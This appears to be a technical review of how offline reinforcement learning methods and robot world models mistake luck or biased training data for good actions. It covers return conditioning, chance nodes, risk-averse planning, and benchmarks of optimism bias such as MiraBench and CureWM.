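When Decision Transformer was given the highest recorded return as its target, it crashed every time the lead vehicle braked. Trajectory Transformer was safe with its default settings, but only because they discard improbable trajectories, which left it close to plain imitation. SPLT replans, so it can speed up once the lead vehicle has passed the point where it would have stopped. This allowed SPLT to do better than a driver who always stays back.

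Villaflor and colleagues then used CARLA, a driving simulator. For the NoCrash test, they trained on about 300,000 steps in one town and tested on 25 routes in another with dense traffic. The Leaderboard test adds manoeuvres such as lane changes, and its score combines route completion, collisions and traffic violations. They also included Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a model-free method that learns values.

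| Method | NoCrash success rate | NoCrash speed (m/s) | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 96.3% | 2.71 | 68.5 | 1.9 |
| IQL | 99.0% | 2.84 | 66.5 | 2.1 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 96.0% | 2.72 | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 92.0% | 2.72 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 2.67 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Imitation | 95.3% | 2.51 | 51.7 | 4.6 |

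IQL was safer and faster than SPLT on NoCrash, and the tuned Decision Transformer had the best Leaderboard score. Tuning its target return required test drives, though, and the best value looked arbitrary to the researchers. With three training runs per method, the gap between SPLT and the tuned Decision Transformer is well within the noise. The CARLA results show a clear advantage for SPLT over Trajectory Transformer's search, but not over value learning.

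### ESPER: conditioning on a cluster's average

*You Can't Count on Luck* presents ESPER, a method that still conditions the policy on returns but first sorts trajectories into clusters and replaces each trajectory's return with its cluster's average. In the five-state example, suitable clusters would be "took action 1", with an average return of 0, and "took action 2", with an average return of 5. A policy conditioned on 5 then always takes action 2.

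The clusters must separate behaviours without separating good luck from bad, and nobody labels the data in advance. ESPER therefore trains two networks against each other. A transition model predicts each next state from the history, the action and the trajectory's cluster label $I(\tau)$. The clustering network assigns the labels so as to minimise

$$-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,I(\tau))+\beta_{\text{adv}}\log p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t,I(\tau)).$$

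The right-hand term penalises labels that help the transition model. Suppose one label covered only the runs in which action 1 led to the state worth 10. The transition model could then predict that state with probability 1 instead of 0.5, and the penalty would rise by $0.69\,\beta_{\text{adv}}$. A label for "took action 1" avoids the penalty because the transition model already receives the action. Putting every trajectory in one cluster would also avoid the penalty, so the left-hand term rewards labels that help predict the actions.

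Once the clusters are fixed, another network learns their average returns, and an ordinary Decision Transformer trains on those averages. *You Can't Count on Luck* compares the result with return conditioning and with CQL, the value-lowering method, on three tasks where the best possible average return is at most 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
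| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, simplified | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the data came from a player who always played there. Some recorded wins were therefore due to the opponent's lapses. The paper's table gives return conditioning an average return of 0.80 on this task, but its text gives an average of no more than 0.2, which corresponds to a 60% win rate. ESPER does better than return conditioning by either figure.

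ESPER's results also stayed closer to their targets. In 2048, changing the target moved its win rate between about 30% and 80%, roughly as requested, and the match improved with more data. In a separate check on the gambling task, which compared versions trained with different settings, those whose labels helped the transition model performed worse, which supports the explanation.

The method depends on a good transition model and on adversarial training, which is sensitive to its settings. Different training runs can also produce different clusters. Even with perfect clusters, two very different behaviours can have the same average return. If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right both average 80, a policy conditioned on a return of 80 learns a mixture of the two, and without memory it may switch sides halfway.

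### Dichotomy of Control: a code without information about chance

*Dichotomy of Control* raises this objection to ESPER and adds that ESPER does not account for random rewards. Its own method conditions the policy on a learned code $z$ for the future instead of on a number. Let $h_t$ be the history up to and including state $s_t$. The code has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,a_t)=0$$

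at every step. Here MI is *mutual information*, which is zero exactly when knowing one quantity does not improve the prediction of the other. The code may therefore contain information about the agent's later actions, but none about how the dice will fall.

Under this constraint, trajectories with code $z$ have the same transition and reward probabilities as the real environment. Their probability is then

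$$p(\tau\mid z)=d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t,z)\,p(r_t\mid h_t,a_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t),$$

which is also the probability of generating them by running the policy. Their average recorded return $V(z)$ is therefore the return the policy will obtain. To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates $V(z)$ for each and uses the code with the highest estimate.

The proof assumes unlimited data and exact training. With a finite dataset, choosing the highest of many estimated values still produces the optimizer's curse, so the constraint removes the overoptimism that comes from luck but not the part that comes from estimation error. In practice, training also enforces the constraint only approximately, through a penalty.

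A simpler alternative is to limit the total information about the future in the code. This limit doesn't distinguish actions from luck, so a strong one removes information about useful behaviour and a weak one leaves in information about luck. *Dichotomy of Control* classes SPLT's limit as weak. The objection seems less serious for SPLT than for a return-conditioned policy, because SPLT evaluates each behaviour in every future, including behaviour that drivers showed only when the car ahead sped up. But the world model then has to predict combinations of behaviour and future that are rare in the data.

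The experiments used three settings:

- In the two-action example where no target return works, with probabilities $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 in place of 1%, return conditioning again averaged 0.5. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average, $1-p$.
- In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. With 30% random actions in the data, Dichotomy of Control, Decision Transformer and the information-limiting method did about equally well. With 70%, the other two were hardly better than imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies.
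- In simulated robot tasks with added noise, both methods that learn a code generally beat Decision Transformer. Dichotomy of Control had a larger advantage on harder bodies such as the humanoid.

The method does not solve *stitching*, the problem of combining good parts of different trajectories.

### Chance nodes and value learning

Game programs have long separated choices from chance by giving each its own kind of node in the search tree. At a decision node, the planner takes the best action. At a *chance node*, it averages over what may happen next:

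$$V(s)=\max_a\ \sum_c \sigma(c\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,c)+\gamma V(s'_{a,c})\right],$$

where $\sigma(c\mid s,a)$ is the probability of chance outcome $c$. This ranks the two actions in the five-state example correctly.

MuZero, which learns a model of a game and searches it, originally had no chance nodes. Its model predicts a value from the starting state and a sequence of actions. Suppose the recorded drivers accelerated a second time only if they had seen the leader speed up after the first. The sequence "accelerate, accelerate" then always ends well in the data, so the model predicts a value of 100 for it, even though a driver who commits to it in advance averages only 35.

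*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines this error and reports that MuZero still did surprisingly well in random environments. The paper attributes this partly to MuZero's learned policy, which discourages the search from exploring unlikely actions. MuZero also averages values over the whole search tree, so the correct value after the first action loses its influence only after many simulations. Both features reduce the error but do not remove it.

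In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) let the search branch over both actions and a learned set of environment responses. They tested the method on chess, treating the opponent as an unpredictable part of the environment, and it outperformed an offline version of MuZero. In *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, Antonoglou et al. (2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each transition into two steps. An action leads with certainty to an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon board after a move but before the next roll. A chance outcome then leads to the next state.

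The model has to learn the chance outcomes itself. In training, an encoder uses the observation that followed each transition to assign it one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns how probable each code is in each afterstate. The search picks actions by their estimated value and the learned policy, but it samples chance outcomes only by their learned probability, so being good for the agent doesn't make an outcome more likely to be sampled. A few lucky samples can still make the search overestimate an action's value, but the search then tries that action more often and its average value falls.

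Schrittwieser (2022), one of the developers of Stochastic MuZero, reported in a blog post that the model found one outcome per afterstate (the position after a move but before any chance event) in Go, which is deterministic, and 21 in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero at Go and clearly beat it at 2048. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) gives Stochastic MuZero's average 2048 score as about 510,000 points.

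Chance nodes make the tree grow quickly, so a search that includes them cannot look as far ahead with the same computation. With about 20 legal moves and 21 possible rolls, three moves with the two rolls between them already give 3.5 million sequences. Sampling helps. Stochastic MuZero used a much smaller search than the strongest setting of the program GNUbg, which examines several million positions per move, and still beat it. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a version that combines this approach with a more efficient search.

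Value learning averages over chance without building a tree. It uses the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],$$

and fits $Q(s,a)$ by squared error to the value of the bracket in each recorded transition. Squared error is smallest at the average, so the lucky and unlucky results of action 1 in the five-state example cancel out to 0. This is why CQL solved the gambling task, and it may also have helped IQL on NoCrash. The maximum over $a'$ applies only to the agent's choice, but it still favours actions whose values the network overestimates, which is the reason for CQL's pessimism.

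### What worst-case planning gives up

SPLT evaluates a plan by its worst predicted future, whereas chance nodes average over all predicted futures. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a common compromise that averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches zero. An example with four lottery tickets shows how much the choice of criterion matters.

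| Ticket | Best outcome | Average | CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always pays 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B: pays 100 with a chance of 99%, otherwise nothing | 100 | 99 | 90 | 0 |
| C: pays 130 with a chance of 90%, otherwise nothing | 130 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| D: pays 200 with a chance of 1%, otherwise nothing | 200 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst tenth of ticket B's outcomes, a tenth pay nothing and the rest pay 100, so the average is 90. Searching for the luckiest trajectory selects D, maximising the average selects C, CVaR at 0.1 selects B, and worst-case planning selects A. CVaR selects A when $\alpha$ is below about 0.017, B between there and 0.4, and C above 0.4.

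Worst-case planning gets 59 less on average than choosing B, in order to avoid B's one-in-a-hundred chance of getting nothing. It also rates B and D as equally good, although B nearly always returns 100 and D nearly always returns nothing. In the car example, it hangs back even if the leader brakes only once in a thousand runs, and so loses almost 30 metres per run. That caution may be reasonable if the rare event is a fatal crash, but a return that counts a crash as minus 100 does not justify it. Worst-case planning also does not guarantee safety with a learned model. SPLT considers only the futures its 16 codes can represent, and these may not include a hazard missing from the data.

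### 1R2R: one aversion to both kinds of uncertainty

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, used CVaR to guard against both model error and randomness in the environment. Their method, 1R2R, fits an ensemble of world models. At each step of a rollout, it samples several possible next states from the ensemble, ranks them by estimated value, and continues from one of the worst fraction $\alpha$. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on these rollouts together with the recorded data. The rollouts contain bad outcomes more often than the real environment does where it is random, and they follow the lower-value predictions where scarce data make the models disagree.

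For a simple case, Rigter and colleagues derive the size of the resulting penalty. Let each model predict a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_A$ (aleatoric), let the models' means vary with standard deviation $\sigma_E$ (epistemic), and let the value change by $K$ per unit of the next state. CVaR is then below the average value by

$$|K|\,\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}\ \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

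where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. At $\alpha=0.1$, the last factor is about 1.75. With $K=1$ and both standard deviations at 10, the penalty is 24.8. Unlimited data would remove $\sigma_E$ but leave a penalty of 17.5. This aversion to real randomness is deliberate.

Applying CVaR at every step is also stricter than applying it to the whole return. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of losing 10. The total loss averages 10 over all runs and 28.5 over the worst tenth of runs. A rollout that keeps only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step loses 10 at every step, or 100 in total. Rigter and colleagues evaluated the methods on whole returns and, as is usual in the field, tuned their settings in the real environment.

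1R2R was tested on two tasks with strong randomness. In one, the agent must exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the other, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method that learns the whole distribution of returns without a world model. RAMBO is the adversarial method that maximises average return.

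| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CQL | 41.7 | 89.4 | 27.2 | 63.5 |
| IQL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 27.1 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the result in the worst tenth of runs and lowered the average by about a fifth. In the HIV drug task, it improved both. IQL's failure on both tasks shows that averaging through the Bellman equation does not ensure good results in a random environment. Rigter and colleagues advise against relying on deterministic benchmarks.

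On the usual deterministic robot tasks, 1R2R was competitive with the best methods. Without risk aversion, training diverged on several datasets, so risk aversion also acted as an uncertainty penalty. 1R2R did poorly on some datasets that mixed medium and expert behaviour. For a walking robot under strong random pushes, it scored 10.8 in the worst tenth of runs, compared with 60.2 for TD3+BC, which combines value learning with imitation.

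### Sequence models and diffusion planners since 2025

Return conditioning has changed little in this respect. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), which proposes a new version of Decision Transformer, describes the usual practice as setting the initial target above the highest theoretically possible return. In a random environment, this conditions the model on the luckiest runs. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) instead resets the target at each step to the best return the data support from there, which helps with stitching. But if the best recorded return from a state came from luck, the target includes that luck.

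Simpler alternatives have the same weakness. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained a small network to imitate the top 10% of trajectories by return. It averaged 78.2 over nine D4RL datasets, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer. They mention that Decision Transformer is known to handle randomness poorly, but they didn't test either method under it. In the five-state example, keeping only the top 10% would have the same effect as the threshold of 10, which leads to the wrong action every time.

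Russo points out that this problem does not arise when a language model generates text, because each word it chooses is simply added to the text so far. No lucky transition can make a bad choice look good when the model is trained to imitate successful answers. A conversation is different because the model does not control the other person's replies.

*Diffusion planners* generate a whole trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Many plan a sequence of states, then use an *inverse-dynamics model* to infer which action leads from the current state to the next planned one. If the planner selects its plan for a high return, the plan can include lucky outcomes. In the five-state example, it would plan to reach the state worth 10, and the inverse-dynamics model would correctly infer action 1, the only action that leads there.

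Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, shows that predicting a future before choosing an action is harmless in itself. If a model samples the future $y$ as it occurs in the data, given history $h$, and then samples an action that fits it, the probability of each action is

$$\int p(a\mid h,y)\,p(y\mid h)\,dy=p(a\mid h).$$

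This is plain imitation, which in the five-state example takes each action half the time and averages 2.5. Starting by selecting the best future instead leads to action 1 and an average of 0. Yu argues that a planner needs to compare the consequences of specified actions to improve on the data.

*DPDP* (2026) partly separates the agent's choices from chance. It keeps the planned transition but adjusts the inferred action towards those that a separate value-trained policy favours. This can help if several actions could produce that transition. But if only a bad gamble could produce it, the inverse-dynamics model gives every other action a probability of zero, and reweighting leaves those probabilities at zero.

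Another recent planner, from *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025), makes its dynamics model depend on the goal, which raised scores on D4RL. This is safe in D4RL's deterministic simulators, but in a random environment such a model can learn that risky actions usually succeed. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) notes a related problem, that most trajectory diffusion models do not output their uncertainty in a form usable by controllers that limit the probability of an accident.

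Current designs therefore still contain the source of the error. It is less clear how much this lowers their return, because deterministic benchmarks cannot measure the effect.

### When the demonstrator knew more than the records show

All these methods learn from the data how the environment responds to each action. Suppose the recorded drivers could see the leader's brake lights, but the dataset contains only positions and speeds. The drivers went at full speed when the lights were off and hung back when the lights were on. Full speed would then always earn 100 in the data. A chance node would give the leader's braking a probability of zero after full speed, and an ESPER cluster of fast drives would average 100. SPLT might avoid this mistake by combining fast driving with the braking recorded in front of slower drivers, if its world model generalises well enough.

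More recordings of the same drivers would not help. The proof for Dichotomy of Control does not cover this situation, because it assumes that outcomes in the data have the same probabilities as in the environment, given the recorded history and action. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments and shows that every method that learns only from such recordings does worse than the best policy in at least one of them, even with unlimited data. A single informative intervention, in which the experimenter sets the action, can remove that loss. For the car, this could mean a few simulated runs at full speed, with the speed chosen without regard to the brake lights.

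## Training data dominated by successful attempts

Most robot recordings show successful attempts at a task. A person steers the arm through the task, and the people who assemble the dataset keep few or no failed attempts. A world model trained on such data learns from thousands of examples of cups being lifted and hardly any of cups being dropped. If a policy closes the gripper beside the cup, the model may still generate a video in which the cup rises. Unlike hazards that are too rare to appear in the records, these failures may be common in use, and they are missing because of how people collected the data.

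A dataset can produce this error if it shows only one action for each scene, or if the person who chose the actions knew something that the recording leaves out.

### One recorded action per scene

*World Models Dream of Success* proves that a model can fit some datasets perfectly while ignoring the action. Let $x$ be the scene, $a$ the action and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the recorded action always follows from the scene, so that $a=\pi(x)$. For any predictor $f(x,a)$, define

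$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x)).$$

The two predictors agree on every record, so they have the same training loss, even though $h$ does not depend on the action. One model may have learned how a grasp works and another only that cups on this table end up on the shelf, but we cannot distinguish them using this data. If every record is a success, a model that always predicts success also fits perfectly.

The proof shows what the data allow, but a trained network may still do better, for example by learning from similar scenes where people acted differently. Matched pairs, in which one action succeeds and another fails from the same scene, rule out the shortcut of ignoring the action. A predictor that ignores the action must give both actions the same probability of success. Its best choice is one half, which gives a log-loss of $2\log 2\approx1.39$ per pair. A predictor that gives the successful action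 95% and the failing one 5% has a log-loss of only 0.10 per pair.

*MiraBench* suggests how a trained model might combine the scene and the action:

$$p(v\mid o_0,a)\ \propto\ p_{\text{prior}}(v\mid o_0)\;p_{\text{residual}}(v\mid o_0,a),$$

where $v$ is the predicted video and $o_0$ the first image. Suppose the scene alone favours success by 99 to 1, and the action is evidence for failure by 20 to 1. The model still predicts success with a probability of 83%. This is a hypothesis about what networks learn, and the benchmark's results are consistent with it without testing it directly.

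### Drivers who overtake only when the road is clear

Suppose drivers behind a slow car can see whether the oncoming lane is clear, which it is 70% of the time, and overtake only when it is. The dataset contains the positions and speeds of the two cars but not the oncoming traffic. Every recorded attempt to overtake succeeds, so the fitted probability of a crash when overtaking is zero. A policy that always overtakes would crash 30% of the time.

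Nobody removed any crashes from this dataset, and the model is right about the drivers in it. The error appears when a different policy chooses the action. Let $u$ be the state of the oncoming lane. The data give

$$P(\text{crash}\mid\text{overtake})=\sum_u P(u\mid\text{overtake})\,P(\text{crash}\mid\text{overtake},u)=0,$$

because the lane was clear whenever a driver overtook. For a policy that cannot see the lane, the correct weights are $P(u)$:

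$$\sum_u P(u)\,P(\text{crash}\mid\text{overtake},u)=0.7\times0+0.3\times1=0.3 .$$

Using the earlier values, overtaking successfully scores 75 metres and staying behind scores 70. If a crash subtracts 100, the model predicts 75 for a policy of always overtaking, but the policy actually averages 45. The recorded drivers averaged 73.5, so the planner does much worse than they did. Plain imitation also does worse than the drivers, because a policy that overtakes 70% of the time without seeing the lane crashes in 21% of runs and averages 52.5.

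An uncertainty penalty does not help, because overtaking makes up 70% of the records and all the networks in an ensemble make similar predictions about it. A few mistakes by the drivers would not help either. If they overtook on one in twenty occasions when the lane was blocked, 2.1% of the recorded overtakes would end in a crash, and the model's estimated value for overtaking would be 72.9, still higher than for staying behind. As with the brake lights, the remedy is to record what the drivers saw or to add runs in which actions are chosen without that information.

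Robot data can have the same gap. An operator may close the gripper only after seeing that the fingers surround the cup, while the fingers are hidden from the recording camera. The robot experiments so far have measured false predictions of success, but not how many of them come from this kind of hidden information.

### MiraBench: actions that should fail

*MiraBench*, published in May 2026, defines *optimism bias* as the share of failing actions for which a model predicts success. Let $a^-$ be an action sequence that fails in reality, $\hat v^-$ the video the model generates for it and $v^{*-}$ the real outcome. With $Y(v,g)=1$ if video $v$ shows goal $g$ achieved and 0 otherwise,

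$$\text{OB}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat v^-,g)\ \middle|\ Y(v^{*-},g)=0\,\right].$$

The benchmark reports *failure preservation*, which is $1-\text{OB}$. It starts from successful recordings, keeps the first image and alters the actions of the robot, a humanoid called GR-1, in one of six ways:

- **Weak grip:** the hand commands drop to half their size from 40% of the way through the episode.
- **Premature release:** the hand commands drop to 2% of their size while the robot carries the object.
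- **Carry slip:** the hand runs about a quarter of the episode ahead of the arm, so it opens too early.
- **Contact oscillation:** both arms shake through three cycles around the time of contact.
- **Wrist tilt:** both wrists turn by an extra 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees.
- **Approach overshoot:** the left arm's joint commands grow by 30%, which carries the hand past the object.

Each of nine tasks includes a weak grip, a premature release and one of four other failures. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judges seven late frames of each generated video, and the majority of those judgments determines the result. The benchmark's automatic judges agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time.

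The test covered 12 model configurations, six that take the robot's motor commands as input and six that take a written instruction. Every column in the table is a percentage, and higher is better. Object consistency measures whether the object keeps its shape, material, size and colour. Task completion refers to normal actions.

| Model | Input | Object consistency | Task completion | Failure preservation |
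|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Motor commands | 21.3 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 43.3 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Motor commands | 38.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 53.0 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 30.5 | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 30.3 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 10.3 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
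| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 51.7 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 65.2 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92.0 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 77.2 | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 85.7 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

DreamDojo is a robot world model trained on large amounts of human video. Its GR1 versions were trained further on recordings of the GR-1 robot, mostly of successful attempts. For the 2-billion-parameter version, this post-training raised task completion from 14 to 92 and lowered failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. For the 14-billion-parameter version, task completion rose from 18 to 92 and failure preservation stayed at 12.8. Without post-training, making the model larger lowered failure preservation from 48.7 to 12.8.

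These differences are based on few cases. Eleven of the twelve failure scores are whole multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. The fall from 48.7 to 23.1 would then be from 19 cases to 9.

The failure score also seems to measure something other than visible success. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18% of tasks under normal actions, yet its score would imply that it showed success for 87% of failing actions. *MiraBench* calls a model biased when its video for the altered action stays aligned with its video for the normal action. A model that barely reacts to the action could therefore score badly even when neither video shows a completed task.

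The scores for text models are not directly comparable, because the prompt describes what goes wrong, for example that the robot releases the apple before it reaches the crate. Even so, Kling's videos showed success in 64% of these cases. Wan 2.1 had the highest failure preservation, but this may be because it rarely generates a recognisable success at all. In a smaller study, human annotators found only 6.9% of its videos physically plausible.

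The largest uncertainty is whether the altered actions fail. *MiraBench* assumes they do but did not execute them to check. *World Models Dream of Success* applied the same six kinds of change, at several strengths, to action sequences for a simulated robot arm and executed them. Of the 1,680 altered sequences, 1,196 still succeeded. Half of the premature releases failed, but only 4% of the carry slips did. The robot and the strengths were different, so these rates do not apply directly to *MiraBench*, but some of the predicted successes that it counts as bias may have been correct.

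### CureWM: training on executed alternatives

In October 2026, *World Models Dream of Success* introduced CureWM, which supplies the matched pairs that demonstrations lack. The method takes a successful demonstration, changes the actions from a chosen moment onward, runs the new sequence in a simulator or on a robot, and records whether the task succeeded. It then continues training an existing world model on the sequences that failed, those that still succeeded, and the original data, without changing the architecture or training objective.

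The main test used Cosmos Policy, a model that outputs actions, predicted images and an estimate of how well the task will go. The tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark with several groups of tasks for a simulated robot arm. CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes from one group, LIBERO-Goal, to 2,000 official recordings. A baseline model trained for the same number of steps on the official recordings alone.

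In the table, optimism is the share of failing actions with a predicted value above 0.5, and false alarms are successful actions with a predicted value of 0.5 or less. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen successful action gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Task success is how often the robot completed its tasks when the model controlled it.

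| Task group | Model | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Baseline | 79.6% | 0.495 | 31.0% | 96.4% |
| Goal | CureWM | 30.2% | 0.743 | 38.0% | 94.8% |
| Spatial | Baseline | 64.0% | 0.522 | 36.3% | 95.6% |
| Spatial | CureWM | 47.7% | 0.629 | 35.0% | 96.2% |
| Object | Baseline | 53.9% | 0.466 | 57.4% | 99.0% |
| Object | CureWM | 37.4% | 0.587 | 59.4% | 99.8% |
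| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 2.5% | 0.483 | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5% | 0.493 | 99.4% | 95.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline completely failed to distinguish successful actions from failing ones, although its training data included 300 failed attempts. CureWM did considerably better, and some of the improvement carried over to two groups for which it had no altered actions. The 30% optimism in the table is the best result from four separately trained versions, which averaged 38% on LIBERO-Goal.

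The gains depended on the kind of failure. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, stayed at chance for contact oscillation, and did not improve for approach overshoot, where it was already 0.88. Most of the extra false alarms came from wrist tilts, for which the false alarm rate rose from 35% to 68%. The test used the same kinds and strengths of change as the training. When the researchers left wrist tilts out of the training, optimism about them rose from 58% to 70% in one of the two sets they checked.

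The comparison on a real robot arm moving a cup used a different model, Ctrl-World, which predicts only video. By an automatic measure, its predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. CureWM reduced this to 10 of 30. Three people also judged 15 of the failing sequences without knowing which model had made each video. They classed eight predictions as successes before CureWM and none afterwards.

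None of this improved control. Average task success across the four LIBERO groups was 96.6% for CureWM, 96.8% for the baseline and 98.7% for the released model before any further training. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, using the predicted values to choose among candidate actions did not clearly help. One version of the training reduced success at opening a drawer there from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Training on failed attempts can teach a model like Cosmos Policy to output the failed actions as well as predict their consequences. When the researchers excluded those actions from the action loss, drawer success rose to 20 of 30.

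### Low optimism without discrimination

On LIBERO-10, all the models had an optimism of only 2.5%, but they also gave a low value to over 99% of successful actions, and AUROC was near 0.5. Low optimism is misleading on its own, because a model that gave every action a value of 0.1 would have no optimism but would be useless for choosing between actions.

One possible reason is that training multiplies the target value for a successful attempt by 0.99 for each remaining step, so the target falls below 0.5 when more than 69 steps remain. In long tasks, a low value can therefore mean only that the end is far away.

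Other training data produced a milder form of the same effect. The researchers compared 140 new failures of the robot's own policy with 140 failures from altered demonstrations, keeping everything else the same. The policy failures reduced optimism from 79% to 67%, but they also lowered the values of successful actions. The average gap between successful and failing actions was only 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the altered demonstrations. The comparison is biased towards the altered demonstrations, because the test used the same kinds of failures as they did.

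Labelling every altered sequence as a failure, as *MiraBench* does in its tests, also gave a misleading result. In the training set, optimism about failures fell to 10%, lower than with correct labels, but the average value of successful actions fell too, to 0.15. Optimism about new failures was 58%, almost twice as high as with correct labels.

### Inflated success rates in policy evaluation

Developers also use world models to estimate how often a finished policy will succeed, which saves time on real robots. A false success in the model inflates the estimate. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that returns camera images and the robot's joint positions to a policy after each group of actions, so the policy can run entirely in the model. The paper compares the success rates of three policies on four tasks in the model with their success rates on a real robot.

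They trained one version with additional failures from a simulator. To create these, they replayed successful grasps with the hand slightly out of place and kept the cases in which the object stayed down. With $x$ the real success rate and $y$ the rate in the model, both in per cent, the best-fitting lines were

$$y=0.76x+18.41\ \text{ without the failures},\qquad y=0.82x+10.53\ \text{ with them}.$$

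For a policy with a real success rate of 20%, the lines give 34% and 27%. At a real rate of 90%, they give 87% and 84%, so the model no longer overestimates. False successes therefore raise the estimates for weak policies most, which makes these policies look closer to strong ones. The correlation with real success rates barely reflects this problem, because adding a constant to every success rate leaves a correlation unchanged. It was 0.93 without the added failures and 0.95 with them.

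*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced false successes without new robot recordings. The researchers shifted the end point of recorded arm movements and had the world model generate videos of the results. There were no real videos to compare these with, but some errors are visible without a comparison, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. People labelled such defects in about 45,000 generated videos, and a second model learned to detect them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the world model generate videos with fewer detected defects.

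In 160 tests with altered actions, human judges found faulty interactions between robot and objects in 48.1% of videos before this training and 6.3% after it. The best competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had faulty interactions in 7.5%, or two more videos. The researchers also predicted the outcomes of 240 action sequences from four policies, in 24 groups of ten. The predicted success rate of a group was wrong by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for a baseline. The errors in the number of successes per group added up to 17, compared with 31 for the baseline.

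Li and colleagues acknowledge that checking for visible defects misses some errors, because a video can look physically plausible and still be wrong. If a gripper holds a bottle slightly too loosely, for example, both a lift and a slip look natural, and a human judge cannot tell which would have happened.

### How a false success becomes a reward

A false success does more damage when a policy trains inside the world model, because the policy learns to repeat the actions that led to it. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example of this setup.

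A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of robot actions. A world model called Prophet generates the resulting video, the policy responds to the last image, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. A separate vision-language model then scores the whole video, and the score is the reward. Zhang and colleagues report that success rates rose by 5–17% on benchmarks and 24–30% on real robots, so training on generated video can work.

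The reward depends only on the generated video. If the video shows a cup in the gripper, the scoring model can describe it correctly and still reward an action that would have missed the cup in reality.

Many of these methods use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same task. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it determines how strongly training reinforces the rollout's actions. Suppose a task is so hard that all eight rollouts in a group should fail, but the world model wrongly predicts that one succeeds. That rollout gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, so the only strong training signal in the group reinforces an action that does not work.

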